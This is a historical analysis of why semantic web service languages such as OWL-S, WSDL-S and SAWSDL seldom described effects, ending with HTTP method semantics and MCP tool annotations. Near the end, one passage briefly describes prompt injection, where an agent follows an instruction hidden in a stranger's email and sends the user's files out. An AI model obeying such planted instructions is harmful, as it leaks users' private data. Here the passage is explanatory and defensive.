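Klusch and Xing found no valid descriptions outside the United States and Europe. They asked a few university groups in Asia and the Pacific and learned that any descriptions from those regions were in project repositories the public could not access.

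### What the search could miss

Closed repositories are the most obvious gap, because companies may have written descriptions for internal use or for business partners that no public search engine would find. Klusch and Xing acknowledged this possibility and noted that there was no experimental evidence for or against it. Such descriptions matter little for the original vision, because a client can't discover a service whose description it can't reach, but they matter more for judging whether anyone found the languages useful.

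Sousuo could also miss public descriptions, because its general search depended on file types and Google's interface supplied at most 1,000 links a day. Klusch and Xing report fairly high recall (the share of relevant descriptions that a search finds). But they could calculate it only against the descriptions their own four methods had found, so a description that all four missed would not lower the figure.

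The overlap between the two methods gives a rough idea of how many descriptions they missed. The general search found 35 and the crawler found 29, but only 6 were the same. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population similarly, by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 35 × 29 ÷ 6, or about 170 descriptions. The estimate assumes that the two methods were independent, but they were not, because the crawler started from links that Sousuo already had. It suggests that there were more than 65 public descriptions, but probably hundreds at most.

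Klusch and Xing write that the crawler explored 11.2 million links at 46 links a minute, which is hard to believe. At that speed it would have needed about 169 days of continuous running, far more than a schedule of one day every two weeks allows. The counts of descriptions do not depend on this claim, but the crawler may have covered less of the web than they report.

### Comparison with WSDL and RDF

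The December run also found 600 different WSDL files, about nine for every semantic description outside the test collections. The real ratio was probably higher, because Klusch and Xing designed Sousuo's crawler and queries mainly to find semantic descriptions. *Semantic Web Service Search* (2015), a survey by Klusch, Kapahnke and colleagues, put the number of publicly available web services in the tens of thousands. That figure is not directly comparable, because it comes from seven years later and includes services that do not use WSDL.

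Klusch and Xing also compared their result with Swoogle, a search engine for semantic web data, which had indexed more than half a million RDF sources. Many people were therefore willing to publish data in the Semantic Web's formats, but they did not publish descriptions of services.

Timing may be part of the explanation for SAWSDL, which became a W3C standard only in August 2007, when most of the searches were already over. Klusch and Xing found that little software supported it yet, though they thought this might soon change. OWL-S was several years older, so this explanation does not apply to it.

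The 2015 survey suggests that little changed afterwards. Klusch and colleagues list several newer tools, including another search engine (S3E) and a platform for building directories of semantic services (iServe), but they report that there was still no central, authoritative public directory. The three public collections they give as examples, OWLS-TC, SAWSDL-TC and hRESTS-TC, are all test collections. When discussing search in peer-to-peer networks, they mention semantic services in passing as an example of rare items.

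### The test collections and the S3 contest

A test collection for service search contains service descriptions, sample requests, and a list of the descriptions relevant to each request. A matchmaker, a program that compares requests with descriptions, ranks the services for each request, and researchers check the ranking against the list. This doesn't require calling any service, so a description can be used in the collection even if there is no working service behind it. The 1,374 descriptions in OWLS-TC and SWS-TC are therefore evidence of research activity, but not of services that a client could have used.

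The international Semantic Service Selection (S3) contest compared matchmakers in this way. Its main measure was average precision, which is 1 if a matchmaker ranks every relevant service above every irrelevant one. In 2012 the highest-scoring matchmakers for OWL-S were iSeM (0.922), SeMa2 (0.877) and Nuwa (0.853), which took from about 2 to 18 seconds per request. XSSD scored 0.795 but took only an eighth of a second.

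These scores show that programs could rank service descriptions well, but they provide little evidence about effects. iSeM and SPARQLent, another matchmaker in the survey, can both compare preconditions and effects. But when Klusch and colleagues describe what the three leading programs had in common, they mention only inputs and outputs. Each program combined logical reasoning about these with other measures of similarity, such as text comparison. The leading programs for SAWSDL, which has no dedicated place for effects, scored between 0.82 and 0.84. The two tracks used different formats, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the SAWSDL results show that a matchmaker could rank services well without information about what any of them changed.

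A contest of this kind also gives researchers little reason to write complete effect descriptions. A bookshop whose description omits its reading club is still a relevant result for someone who wants a book, so the matchmaker would not lose any points.

### Why the number of effect descriptions is lower still

Klusch and Xing counted whole descriptions rather than effects, and an OWL-S description can pass a validator without containing a single Result. The 67 descriptions are therefore an upper limit on the effect descriptions that Sousuo found outside the test collections. Despite the word "deployed" in their title, they also included descriptions regardless of whether they were connected to a deployed service. The count does not show how many of the 67 stated any effects, or how many a client could have acted on.

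A client on the open web in 2008 could not have relied on effect descriptions to plan or approve calls, because almost no services had semantic descriptions of any kind. That scarcity doesn't show that effects were less popular than the rest of OWL-S, since providers who published nothing left out semantic inputs and outputs too. Evidence about effects in particular comes from W3C's attempt to produce a standard, where the participants kept some parts of the earlier proposals and removed others.

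### The effect element in WSDL-S

Akkiraju and colleagues proposed WSDL-S in 2005 to add semantics to the WSDL files that developers already had, without making them learn a new language. They objected that OWL-S required providers to describe inputs and outputs a second time and assumed everyone would use OWL for their ontologies. In WSDL-S, providers add references from parts of a WSDL file to concepts in an ontology of their choice.

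WSDL-S had dedicated elements for preconditions and effects, which a provider placed inside the operation they described. The main example is an operation for processing a purchase order:

- Precondition: AccountExists
- Effect: ItemReserved

Each name refers to a concept in a purchase-order ontology. The provider could write a formula as text instead of a reference, but could not use both in the same element. A reference was far simpler than a Result in OWL-S but much less informative, because by itself it does not specify which item the seller reserves or for how long. A program that knew the ontology could still use the reference to distinguish an operation that reserves something from one that doesn't.

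Akkiraju and colleagues defined an effect more loosely than OWL-S did. An effect could describe a change, such as a debit to a credit card account, or "simply state that the output is returned". The second use removes the distinction OWL-S made between outputs and effects. A client therefore could not conclude that an operation changed anything just because its description included an effect element.

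The text of Akkiraju and colleagues' specification allows at most one effect per operation, to keep the specification simple, but the accompanying grammar allows any number. They wrote that the field needed more research and more concrete examples before programs could match services by preconditions and effects, and they left the subject for a later revision.

W3C's response was friendly. In *Team Comment on Web Service Semantics*, Bournez noted that WSDL 2.0 already had inputs and outputs but not preconditions or effects. She added that W3C was already preparing a working group on semantic annotations.

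### How the charter excluded effects

The working group was to define a simple, generic way of attaching semantics to a WSDL file. W3C's *Semantic Annotations for WSDL Working Group Charter* (2005) named WSDL-S as one of its inputs, but listed four things the group was not chartered to do. One was to "discuss expression of Web services constraints and capabilities, including precondition and effect", which also ruled out standardizing effects. Another was to add semantics for components that WSDL 2.0 did not define, which might have excluded effects even without the first exclusion.

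In March 2006, Bijan Parsia, one of the Maryland researchers behind the SHOP2 work, called the exclusion disturbing and asked for the reason. Jacek Kopecky, the proposed chair, replied in a personal capacity that there seemed to be little agreement about how to model preconditions and effects, and perhaps none even about the terms (Kopecky, 2006). WSMO had four kinds of condition, so the two elements in WSDL-S were too restrictive for it.

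Parsia disagreed, replying that preconditions and effects had a standard meaning in the planning community and that semantic web services had taken the terms from there. If WSMO's designers had "corrupted standard terms", he said, that was their problem. He also joked that there was little agreement about any of this, which implies that disagreement was a poor reason to single out effects.

Kopecky described the state of the field accurately, as the earlier mailing-list disputes over the word "effect" show. Parsia's alternative was reasonable too. W3C could have adopted the planners' definition and let WSMO's users translate into it. But a group that was supposed to finish in about a year would have had to choose one research community's model over another's. A version of the charter last modified on March 21, the day after Kopecky's reply, still contained the exclusion.

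The question came up again in March 2007, when Florian Lautenbacher pointed out on the mailing lists that OWL-S, WSMO, WSDL-S and SWSF had all recognized preconditions and effects as important, and asked why the working group had removed them. Kopecky (2007), now the chair, answered that W3C had settled the scope before the group began work, starting from "the subset that people actually agreed on" because there was so little consensus on the details.

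### What SAWSDL kept from WSDL-S

According to W3C's *Semantic Annotations for WSDL Working Group* page, the group started in April 2006 and finished in August 2007. It produced Semantic Annotations for WSDL and XML Schema (SAWSDL), which became a W3C Recommendation on August 28, 2007, a status that OWL-S and WSMO never reached.

*Semantic Annotations for WSDL* (Farrell and Lausen, 2006), the group's first public draft, already omitted the dedicated elements for preconditions and effects. It reused the purchase-order example without its precondition and effect. In WSDL-S, the sentence introducing the annotation of operations had described "inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects" as providing a logical way of capturing what an operation means, and the draft cut this list to inputs and outputs. Joel Farrell of IBM was an author of WSDL-S and an editor of the draft, so the omissions were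 not due to unfamiliarity with the proposal.

The final standard, *Semantic Annotations for WSDL and XML Schema* (Farrell and Lausen, 2007), defines three attributes. The table compares them with the parts of WSDL-S.

| WSDL-S (2005) | SAWSDL (2007) |
|---|---|
| modelReference, a reference to one concept | modelReference, which can now contain several references |
| schemaMapping, a link to rules for converting data | Two attributes, one for each direction of conversion |
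| Category element for a service's interface | No element; modelReference can refer to a category |
| Precondition element | No element |
| Effect element | No element |

The standard also dropped the category element, but it explains how to use modelReference instead and has an appendix of examples. It has no comparable instructions for preconditions and effects.

### What modelReference can attach to an operation

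A provider can still use modelReference to link an operation to almost anything with a web address, including a class in an ontology, a logical relation or an axiom. In the standard's example, the order operation refers to the concept RequestPurchaseOrder. Farrell and Lausen describe such a reference as a "verb" that roughly indicates whether the service fits a request. They also allow it to specify "behavioral aspects" of the operation. That phrase is broad enough to include effects, and it was not in the first draft's section on operations.

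SAWSDL lets a provider refer to an effect but provides no way to mark the reference as an effect. A seller could move the WSDL-S example to SAWSDL by attaching three references to the order operation: RequestPurchaseOrder, AccountExists and ItemReserved. Under the standard, all three apply to the operation, but the standard defines no relationship between them. A client cannot determine whether the customer needs an account before ordering or whether the order creates one. It also cannot determine whether the order reserves the item or requires the customer to have reserved it already.

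Kopecky thought this was good enough, and expected SAWSDL to be as useful as WSDL-S. In WSMO, a provider can name the object that contains the preconditions and effects, and use that name in the modelReference. The client follows the reference and finds the preconditions and effects labeled as such. But SAWSDL doesn't set a common language for these descriptions, so the client needs software that understands WSMO, and different software if another provider refers to a description in OWL-S.

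David Martin, the editor of OWL-S, raised a related problem on the mailing list. Preconditions and effects often share variables, but a tool that reads only the WSDL file would treat the objects they refer to as unconnected. For example, a precondition might require that an account exists, and an effect might be that the seller debits an account. If the WSDL file refers to the precondition and effect separately, it doesn't show that they concern the same account. Putting both formulas in one external description, as Kopecky suggested, would solve this, but only for clients that can read that description.

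The working group's usage guide, also titled *Semantic Annotations for WSDL and XML Schema* (Akkiraju and Sapkota, 2007), has a short section on conditions, which Kopecky recommended to Lautenbacher. It attaches one rule to an operation's input and three to its output. The input rule limits shipping to packages of at most 50 pounds going to North America or Europe, and requires delivery between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. with at least two working days' notice. One output rule, that the seller charges nothing if the order arrives late, is close to a real effect.

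The example is a poor one for providers to follow. The standard defines the meaning of modelReference on operations and data types, among other things, but not on the input and output elements where the guide puts the rules. A client can tell which rules are preconditions only from the names "inputRule" and "outputRule1". The rules are about purchase orders, but the operation in the listing only checks whether an item is available. Akkiraju and Sapkota warn that they do not guarantee the formulas are correct, and at least one is wrong. One version of the rule that customers can track an order only for its first 30 days has the test reversed, so that tracking is unavailable during those days.

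Kopecky called SAWSDL's modelReference attribute "enough of a hook" for preconditions and effects. Klusch and colleagues later wrote that SAWSDL does not allow them to be specified. Both descriptions are defensible, because a provider can attach an effect to an operation, but a client that knows only the standard cannot recognize it as an effect. A client needs to be able to do so when it is about to spend money.

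In his 2007 message, Kopecky predicted that a small shared vocabulary would follow, with terms such as "category", "precondition" and "effect", so that providers could state what kind of thing each reference was. SOA4ALL, a European research project, planned to propose a new W3C group once WSMO-Lite was ready, and drafted a charter for it. The project noted that SAWSDL "does not standardize any concrete semantics". It also argued that a standard requires a clear prevailing direction, and made finding one its first goal. In the 2015 survey, Klusch and colleagues list languages for describing semantic services, and SAWSDL is still the only one they call a W3C standard.

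## Why so few services described their effects

Since at least 2004, participants had been discussing possible reasons why providers published so few descriptions of effects. Some blamed the difficulty of the formulas, others blamed the lack of software that used them, and others doubted that companies needed such descriptions at all. W3C's decision to leave effects out of SAWSDL came too late to explain the shortage before 2007.

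### The 2004 discussion of OWL-S and industry

In November 2004, the month OWL-S was submitted to W3C, Josh Grob (2004) of BBN Technologies asked on a W3C mailing list why companies were adopting OWL-S more slowly than RDF and OWL. He wondered whether it was too early to tell, whether there were too few examples or tools, and whether competing standards made OWL-S less important. Eight replies over the next two weeks give a good picture of what people close to the field believed.

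Most of them said, in different ways, that it was too early. Joseph Chiusano of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton said companies were still adopting WSDL and SOAP, the message protocol that usually accompanied it. Michael Uschold of Boeing cited a 2003 conference talk in which Michael Brodie of Verizon said that his company, which had won an award for innovation in information technology, had two web services, or possibly one. David Martin, the editor of OWL-S, wrote that OWL's predecessor had a long head start and had received more attention from key people. Katia Sycara of Carnegie Mellon University, another of the designers, urged patience, noting that the paper clip took 20 years to perfect.

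Ordinary web services spread much faster than semantic descriptions of them. In a paper for W3C's 2005 workshop, Akkiraju and colleagues wrote that large enterprises were deploying up to several thousand services. Yet in early 2008, Klusch and Zhing used the Sousuo search engine and found only a few dozen semantic descriptions outside the test collections. Newness may explain a slow start, but it doesn't explain why descriptions remained rare after the services were deployed.

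None of the eight replies mentions preconditions or effects. The writers were explaining why interest in OWL-S as a whole was weak, and several had a stake in the answer. Martin and Sycara were defending their own language. John Davies of BT recommended considering WSMO, which BT helped submit to W3C the following June. Adrian Walker ended his reply by recommending his own company's alternative. Javier Cámara, a software architect at Software AG in Spain, is probably the most useful source, because he was reading both specifications at the time to choose one for a project.

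### The cost of writing formulas

Writing an effect as a logical formula takes a skill that few programmers have, so providers may have found it too much work. In their 2026 retrospective, Polleres and colleagues write that semantic web services remained largely academic "partially because of the high effort" that formal descriptions required. They give no figures for this effort, so the explanation is their judgment as participants.

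Walker had made a similar complaint about the notation in 2004. He found OWL and its relatives "painful to read, and near impossible to write correctly", and quoted Ian Horrocks, whom he counted among OWL's originators, as saying that "no sane person" would write directly in them. Published examples for OWL-S, SWSF and SAWSDL support his complaint, because they contain conditions that are reversed or lack a "not". Experts wrote those examples, so a programmer at a hotel was unlikely to do better.

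Horrocks instead concluded from the same fact that convenience features could be left to tool builders, so that people would not have to write the notation themselves. Sycara's group had just released such a tool. It translated a developer's Java code into WSDL and then into OWL-S. The developer then edited the profile, process model and grounding, and the tool helped to advertise the service, generate a client and make the call. Sycara stressed that the process was not fully automatic.

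Such a tool can copy a service's inputs and outputs from the WSDL file, but the file doesn't list effects. The developer still has to decide what the service changes and find terms for it, so better tools would have reduced the typing without making effects much easier to work out.

A provider also has to compare the effort with the return. Suppose a description costs a hotel $5,000 and the hotel earns $10 on each booking. The description pays for itself after 500 extra bookings from clients that use it. If there are no such clients, even a $50 description loses money.

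### The missing client

In 2005 such clients hardly existed. According to W3C's report on the Innsbruck workshop, most organizations working with semantic services were making only modest investments in research and prototypes, and the chairs knew of no vendor committed to selling tools. They noted that a new standard usually gets its momentum from large projects and committed vendors. They also recorded doubts about whether anyone had enough incentive to develop the ontologies and provide the tools and training.

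WSDL did not have this problem, because programs used WSDL files to build and check messages. But preconditions and effects "are not required to invoke a given service", as Akkiraju and colleagues note. A client that ignored them could still book a room, so a provider lost no existing business by leaving them out.

Polleres and colleagues write that the lack of descriptions also kept registries and engines at a mostly conceptual or prototype stage, including WSMX, the reference software for running WSMO services. Developers had little reason to build better clients when clients had almost no descriptions to read.

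Aidan Hogan's *The Semantic Web*, a review of two decades of criticism of the Semantic Web, describes the same chicken-and-egg problem for data. Advocates of Linked Data (RDF datasets published on the web with links between them) persuaded many organizations to publish by implicitly promising that applications would follow. The applications did not appear, and many of the datasets went offline. Hogan concludes that data published without a particular application in mind is harder for every application to use.

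He also gives a counterexample, Schema.org, which is a shared vocabulary for adding structured data to web pages. Search engines, which people already used, display some of that data in their results, such as ratings and images. Pages with these richer results attract more clicks, so many website owners have done the extra work of adopting the vocabulary. W3C's workshop report names no company that planned to offer a similar benefit to services that described their effects.

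This explanation is incomplete, though. Search engines could reward structured data because they already had the users. Somebody could have tried to build an equally useful client for services, and the researchers had public money and working planners. No company did, which suggests another cause, perhaps the state of the languages or a lack of demand for combining unfamiliar services.

### Industries without a shared vocabulary

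A client can't use even a perfect formula if it doesn't know the terms. Akkiraju and colleagues show how easily this happens within a single company, where one system calls its fields "itemID", "dueDate" and "quantity" and another calls them "UPC", "itemDeliveryTime" and "numberOfItems". The problem is larger between companies, and at the Innsbruck workshop Cardoso did not see the vocabularies of different industries converging. Amit Sheth, one of the designers of WSDL-S, thought it was too early to standardize them.

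Xuan Shi (2006) of West Virginia University argued on the mailing list that the approach contradicted itself. According to Shi, its advocates proposed connecting services through ontologies because they assumed that service providers would never agree on anything. But an ontology is by definition a shared view of a subject, so people who could not agree on an interface would have to agree on an ontology instead.

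Hogan points out that ontologies do not resolve disagreements about definitions, and that more detailed ontologies require people to have resolved them beforehand. For example, an ontology might include the reasonable axiom that every mayor is a person, but the town of Sunol, California once elected a dog. Hogan also gives evidence that agreement is possible. SNOMED CT, a detailed medical ontology, shows that people can agree with enough will and organization, and schema.org shows that many websites can agree on simple definitions if they have an incentive.

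In both of Hogan's examples, agreement looks as much like a result of demand as a condition for it. The vocabulary could also have been small. At the workshop, a participant named Williams wanted something like Dublin Core, a short list of terms for describing documents. Even an unambitious list would do if people could be encouraged to use it. Terms for charging a card, canceling a booking and deleting a record would have covered many of the effects that matter to a customer. The lack of a shared vocabulary was an obstacle, but other fields overcame it when they had a reason to.

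### Building a travel agent with OWL-S 1.0

The best evidence about the state of the languages comes from people who tried to build something with them. In *Pitfalls of OWL-S*, Balzer, Liebig and Wagner (2004) tested whether OWL-S was ready for practical use by building a prototype of an autonomous travel agent that helps users arrange hotels online. They used OWL-S 1.0 with UDDI, WSDL and SOAP.

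They got the prototype to work, but only with workarounds. They had problems with the validity of OWL-S documents, with matching requests to profiles, and with executing processes. In their view, these faults "severely limit" how far a program could find, configure, combine and run services automatically, which was almost everything OWL-S was meant to do. They hoped their solutions would help the project.

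Even passing data to a service could be difficult. A client that reasons in OWL has to convert its data into the XML that the service expects, and the OWL-S designers proposed doing this with XSLT, a language for transforming one XML document into another. Balzer and Liebig (2004) pointed out that the same OWL data can be written in XML in many ways. For example, a hotel's price might appear inside the entry for the hotel or in a separate entry that refers to it. An XSLT stylesheet works on the written form, so the programmer may need a different stylesheet for each one. Balzer and Liebig proposed a mapping based on the meaning of the data instead.

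This fault concerns sending a request, which every client has to do, so even a client that ignored effects would run into it.

Others found the languages unfinished. Evan Wallace of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in the 2004 discussion that parts of OWL-S were still changing and that its tools were much less mature than those for OWL and RDF. Cámara admitted that some things in both OWL-S and WSMO made no sense to him or seemed pointless, and that others he needed were missing. He called their foundation in logic "somewhat of a barrier".

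In the workshop report, the chairs wrote that many questions remained about which conditions and effects a provider could express, how a program should evaluate them, and how people would manage the ontologies and knowledge bases behind them. One participant, Mischkinsky, thought a technology should be past the research stage before anyone standardizes it.

Designers kept working on these languages. OWL-S 1.1 came out in the same month that Balzer and colleagues presented their paper, and WSMO followed in 2005, but neither attracted many providers. An unfinished language would certainly discourage a company, but low use may also have kept the languages unfinished, since a language with few users gets few bug reports and little money for fixes. Evidence from outside users remained scarce for years. *Semantic Business Process Management*, a study in a related field that applied ontologies to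 business processes, noted that empirical tests of the technology's practical relevance were still missing, and its researchers had to begin by giving practitioners a prototype and interviewing them.

### Competing frameworks

A company choosing between two languages may sensibly wait to see which one is more widely adopted. Cámara, who faced this choice, saw OWL-S as closer to W3C, but WSMO seemed to him to have more papers, experience and examples. Davies wrote that, with both still developing, it was unsurprising that few industrial companies had adopted OWL-S, and that it was "too early to make this call". Wallace listed nine other languages for describing processes, including several existing standards, and did not find that OWL-S stood out.

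Speakers at the Innsbruck workshop presented five frameworks in a single session. Reitbauer, another participant, said that customers wanted to be sure a technology would be widely adopted, and asked the researchers for an agreed model. Gandon, also a participant, wanted the approaches brought together before their differences undermined the goal of getting services to work together.

Few providers used SAWSDL either, even though it worked with any ontology language, which suggests that the choice between languages was not the main obstacle. This is weak evidence, because most of the Sousuo searches behind the count took place before the standard was final.

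Competition did harm effects in one way, if Kopecky was right that disagreement over how to model them kept them out of SAWSDL.

### Partners who already knew each other

Semantic descriptions were meant for clients using a service for the first time. When a company buys bolts from the same supplier every month, its programmers can read the supplier's documentation and call someone if it is unclear, and a contract specifies who pays if an order goes wrong. An effect formula would not entitle the buyer to a refund, and it would add little to what the buyer already knows.

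Cámara's project fits this account. He needed to integrate systems inside a corporation, not on the open internet, and was considering more conventional programming methods. *Targeting the Enterprise Means Ignoring the World* (2007), a paper for another W3C workshop, states that companies had exposed only a "trivial number" of SOAP services to business partners or the public. If there were few unfamiliar services to call, there was little need for a program that could understand them.

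In *The Myth of Open Web Services*, Petrie and Bussler (2008) doubted that this would change soon. They thought problems of trust, reliability and incompatible data would probably prevent people from combining services freely across the internet. They expected "service parks" to succeed instead. In these managed environments, an owner simplifies data exchange, makes the services more reliable and stakes its brand on them. Users rely largely on the owner, so a provider's own formal description matters less.

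Descriptions can still be useful to a company that knows its partners. A company with several thousand internal services has trouble keeping track of what each one does, and Akkiraju and colleagues presented WSDL-S as a remedy. A new programmer there would also like to know which services charge a customer. *Targeting the Enterprise Means Ignoring the World* disputes the scale of the problem and calls the use of web services inside companies "extremely modest". The WSDL-S paper was arguing for better web service tools and the other paper for abandoning web services, and neither supports its claim about internal use with a count. Search engines couldn't reach services inside these companies, so nobody knows how many companies wrote semantic descriptions for their own use.

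### The move to simpler web interfaces

If developers stopped writing WSDL files, OWL-S and SAWSDL lost the documents they were meant to extend. *Targeting the Enterprise Means Ignoring the World* argues for this change, presenting SOAP services as software for use within companies and the Web as the better technology for everyone, because a web address can supply information and links to related information.

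That paper is advocacy, and it was published in 2007, after OWL-S had already gone more than two years with few users. A move to simpler interfaces can explain why semantic descriptions did not catch on later, but not why they failed at first. The move was also not universal. Polleres and colleagues report that companies still use SOAP and WSDL to some extent, especially in regulated industries.

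The simpler interfaces also left the original question open, since an ordinary web request can charge a card just as a SOAP message can. Researchers developed hRESTS to add semantics to these interfaces, but the public collection of hRESTS descriptions that Klusch and colleagues named in their 2015 survey of the field was again a test collection. The interfaces did have HTTP's coarse distinction between requests that only read and requests that may change something, which proved much more popular than any formula.

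### Descriptions that nobody checked

A client that spends money based on a service's description needs that description to be true, but OWL-S and WSMO had no procedure for checking this. At the Innsbruck workshop, a participant named Brown asked for "governance", meaning that organizations must have ontologies and be able to show that they are valid.

Hogan explains that errors are worse for programs that reason than for people who read, because a program takes the published statements as true and derives new ones from them, and each step adds another chance of error. Suppose 95 percent of effect descriptions are correct and the rest contain honest mistakes, independent of one another. If a plan depends on ten descriptions, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

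However, Hogan notes that the ordinary web is also full of errors, and that people cope by finding reliable sources and estimating how far to trust the rest. Researchers have tried to do the same for semantic data, for instance by using links between sites to judge which sources to believe. This would help a client avoid an unknown bookshop, but not detect that a well-known bookshop's purchase service also starts a subscription.

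There is little sign that this worry kept anyone from publishing, so it is mostly conjecture as a cause of the low numbers. None of the eight people in the 2004 discussion complained about false descriptions, and so few descriptions existed that hardly anyone could have had a bad experience with one. Petrie and Bussler include trust among their reasons, but they were making a prediction about open services in general. The lack of checking would have become a serious problem if the descriptions had spread, particularly for clients that had to approve calls.

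### Testing the explanations against each other

The difficulty of describing effects was not the main obstacle, because very few providers published descriptions without effects either. OWL-S allowed such descriptions by making Results optional, and SAWSDL was designed for them. Even UDDI entries, which required no logic, attracted too little interest to keep the big public registries open. Most providers described nothing beyond their message formats, for the same reasons that they didn't describe their effects.

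The difficulty of effects does explain a smaller gap. Few of the researchers' own systems made real use of effects, even though their builders had already accepted the extra work of ontologies and were not waiting for customers. The builders left effects out because nobody had settled how to write or evaluate them, and because their systems could combine services without them.

If services lacked descriptions because annotation took too much work, easier methods should have spread, but almost no descriptions made with them appeared on the public web. In WSDL-S, an effect could be a single reference to a concept such as ItemReserved. Akkiraju and colleagues chose this design because they thought industry would reject OWL-S and WSMO as "revolutionary" and preferred gradual change. They also cite two semi-automatic tools from 2004, ASSAM and the METEOR-S annotation framework, which helped providers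 link parts of a WSDL file to concepts in an ontology. Sycara's tool produced much of an OWL-S description from existing code.

This is evidence that effort was not the decisive factor, but it is imperfect evidence. The tools were research software, and providers had only a few years to try them before the Sousuo searches ended in early 2008. Referring to ItemReserved takes little work only if somebody has already built an ontology that contains it. None of the tools could find effects in a WSDL file that did not mention them, so they reduced the work of describing effects much less than the work of describing inputs and outputs.

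Comparing cases where publishers had users with cases where they didn't helps separate the role of effort from the role of reward. The effort ratings are rough judgments because nobody measured effort.

| What people published | Effort | Programs that used it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-S and WSMO effect formulas | High | Research prototypes | Almost none on the public web |
| WSDL-S effect references | Low, given an ontology | Research prototypes | Almost none on the public web |
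| Linked Data | Moderate to high | Few | Many datasets, of which many went offline |
| WSDL files | Moderate | Ordinary web service software | Wide use in companies |
| Schema.org data | Low | Search engines | Wide use on websites |

Publishers kept up the work in the two cases where widely used programs depended on or rewarded it. WSDL-S shows that low effort was not enough without such programs. Linked Data suggests that publishers will sometimes put in considerable effort for a promised benefit, but may not maintain the result if the benefit doesn't arrive. The table has no example of a formal and difficult description that a popular program rewarded, so it can't show whether reward alone would have been enough to get publishers to write effect formulas.

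The best-supported explanation is therefore that no client gave providers a reason to write descriptions. This accounts for the lack of descriptions both with and without effects, and it fits both the workshop report and the later success of schema.org. Descriptions also took a lot of work to write, which probably mattered more for effects than for any other part of a description. Several participants blamed the amount of work, but nobody had a reason to do it.

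It is unclear from the evidence whether so few services described their effects because no client used the descriptions or because companies didn't want such a client. If companies dealt only with partners they knew, they would not have wanted a client that finds unfamiliar providers, and no vendor would have built one. If they did want one, the registries would still have been empty, because providers would not write descriptions until a client used them, and vendors would not build a client until there were descriptions to use. To tell which explanation is right, a company with many users would have had to offer such a client and see whether providers responded, and there is no record of anyone trying this.

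Problems with the languages' quality and the rivalry between them are well documented, but most of the evidence for how they affected adoption comes from a few people writing in 2004 and 2005. These problems explain why effects were dropped from the standard better than they explain why providers stayed away. For this period, the main source for the claim that simpler web interfaces drew developers away is someone who wanted developers to switch to those interfaces.

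## Simple effect labels, from HTTP methods to agent tools

Providers published almost no effect formulas, but nearly every request on the web already included a one-word label for its effects. HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange messages, requires the client to name a method in each request, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form. The method indicates whether the client is asking for a change. MCP's labels for agent tools apply the same idea with a few more distinctions.

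### Safe and idempotent methods

The current HTTP standard, RFC 9110 (2022), defines a method as *safe* if it is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is an example. A method is *idempotent* if sending the same request several times should have the same effect on the server as sending it once. All safe methods are idempotent. So are PUT, which stores a document at a given address, and DELETE, because deleting a document a second time changes nothing further. POST is neither safe nor idempotent.

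Programs act on these properties without knowing anything else about a website:

- Search engine crawlers follow links, which send GET requests, but generally avoid submitting POST forms.
- Browsers can fetch a page before the user asks for it, and they usually warn the user before sending a POST form a second time.
- Caches reuse stored replies to GET requests. When an unsafe request to the same address succeeds, they stop relying on the stored copy.
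- Retry logic can resend an idempotent request if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The standard advises against doing this with other requests unless the client knows that repeating them is harmless.

"Safe" describes what the client requests, but does not guarantee that the server changes nothing. The standard mentions servers that log each request and advertisers who are charged when somebody clicks an ad. The client did not ask for these effects, so under the label's definition it is not responsible for them.

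In 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Some web applications used the wrong method for actions such as deleting a page, triggering them with ordinary links. Customers of Backpack, an online organizer made by 37signals, reportedly lost pages because the accelerator followed their "delete" links. The "Are you sure?" dialogs did not help, since they appeared only when a person clicked.

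By the rules of HTTP, the applications were at fault. RFC 9110 makes a site's owner responsible for making sure a GET request does not perform an action such as a deletion, even if the address contains the word "delete". The incorrect GET label had caused little trouble while only people clicked on these links, but it became dangerous when a program started to rely on it. Crawlers had probably missed the links because they were on pages that required a login, whereas the accelerator ran on the user's own computer.

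WSDL 2.0 adopted the label for safety from this scheme but not the one for idempotence. Its optional attribute wsdlx:safe marks a single operation as safe. If a client calls the service over HTTP and the WSDL file doesn't specify a method, the client uses GET for operations marked safe and POST for all others. The hotel's CheckAvailability operation would use GET and MakeReservation would use POST.

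### The four hints in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) added labels for tools, which it calls annotations, in March 2025. A provider offers its tools through a program called an MCP server, which sends the client each tool's name, description and input format. The server can also send four yes-or-no hints about each tool. A March 2026 blog post by the MCP project gives each hint's default and an example of how a client could use it.

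| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things | True | Show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
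| openWorldHint | The tool interacts with external entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

MCP's defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A client should assume that a tool without hints may change things, destroy things, do further damage when repeated, and reach outside systems. This is the opposite of the Maryland group's rule, which let the SHOP2 planner call any OWL-S process that had outputs but no listed effects. If a provider forgets a label, the client asks the user an unnecessary question instead of deleting something without approval. But this works only if clients follow the defaults, and the project acknowledges that some follow them more strictly than others.

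Unlike the other three hints, openWorldHint concerns what a call may return as well as what it does. A language model can mistake an instruction in an email or web page for one from its user. The blog post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's email, follow an instruction hidden in it, and send the user's files to the stranger. The risk depends on the combination of tools in a session, so no label on a single tool can express it.

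### Labeling four tools

The table applies the hints to four simple tools, taking "destructive" in its narrow sense of deleting or overwriting something.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | True | Not applicable | Not applicable | True |
| Send mail | False | False | False | True |
| Charge a card | False | False | False | True |
| Delete a file on the user's computer | False | True | True | False |

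Searching a mailbox changes nothing, so there is no change to label as destructive or not. The mailbox is a closed collection, but strangers wrote many of its messages, so "true" is the more cautious value for openWorldHint. A company that runs its own mail server might reasonably choose "false". According to the blog post, "external" can mean anything beyond a corporate network or beyond the local machine.

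Deleting a file is destructive but idempotent, as long as no new file takes the same address between attempts. A client could safely retry the deletion after a lost reply, but it should still ask before the first attempt. Sending an email is neither destructive nor idempotent, because it deletes nothing but a retry could send the message twice.

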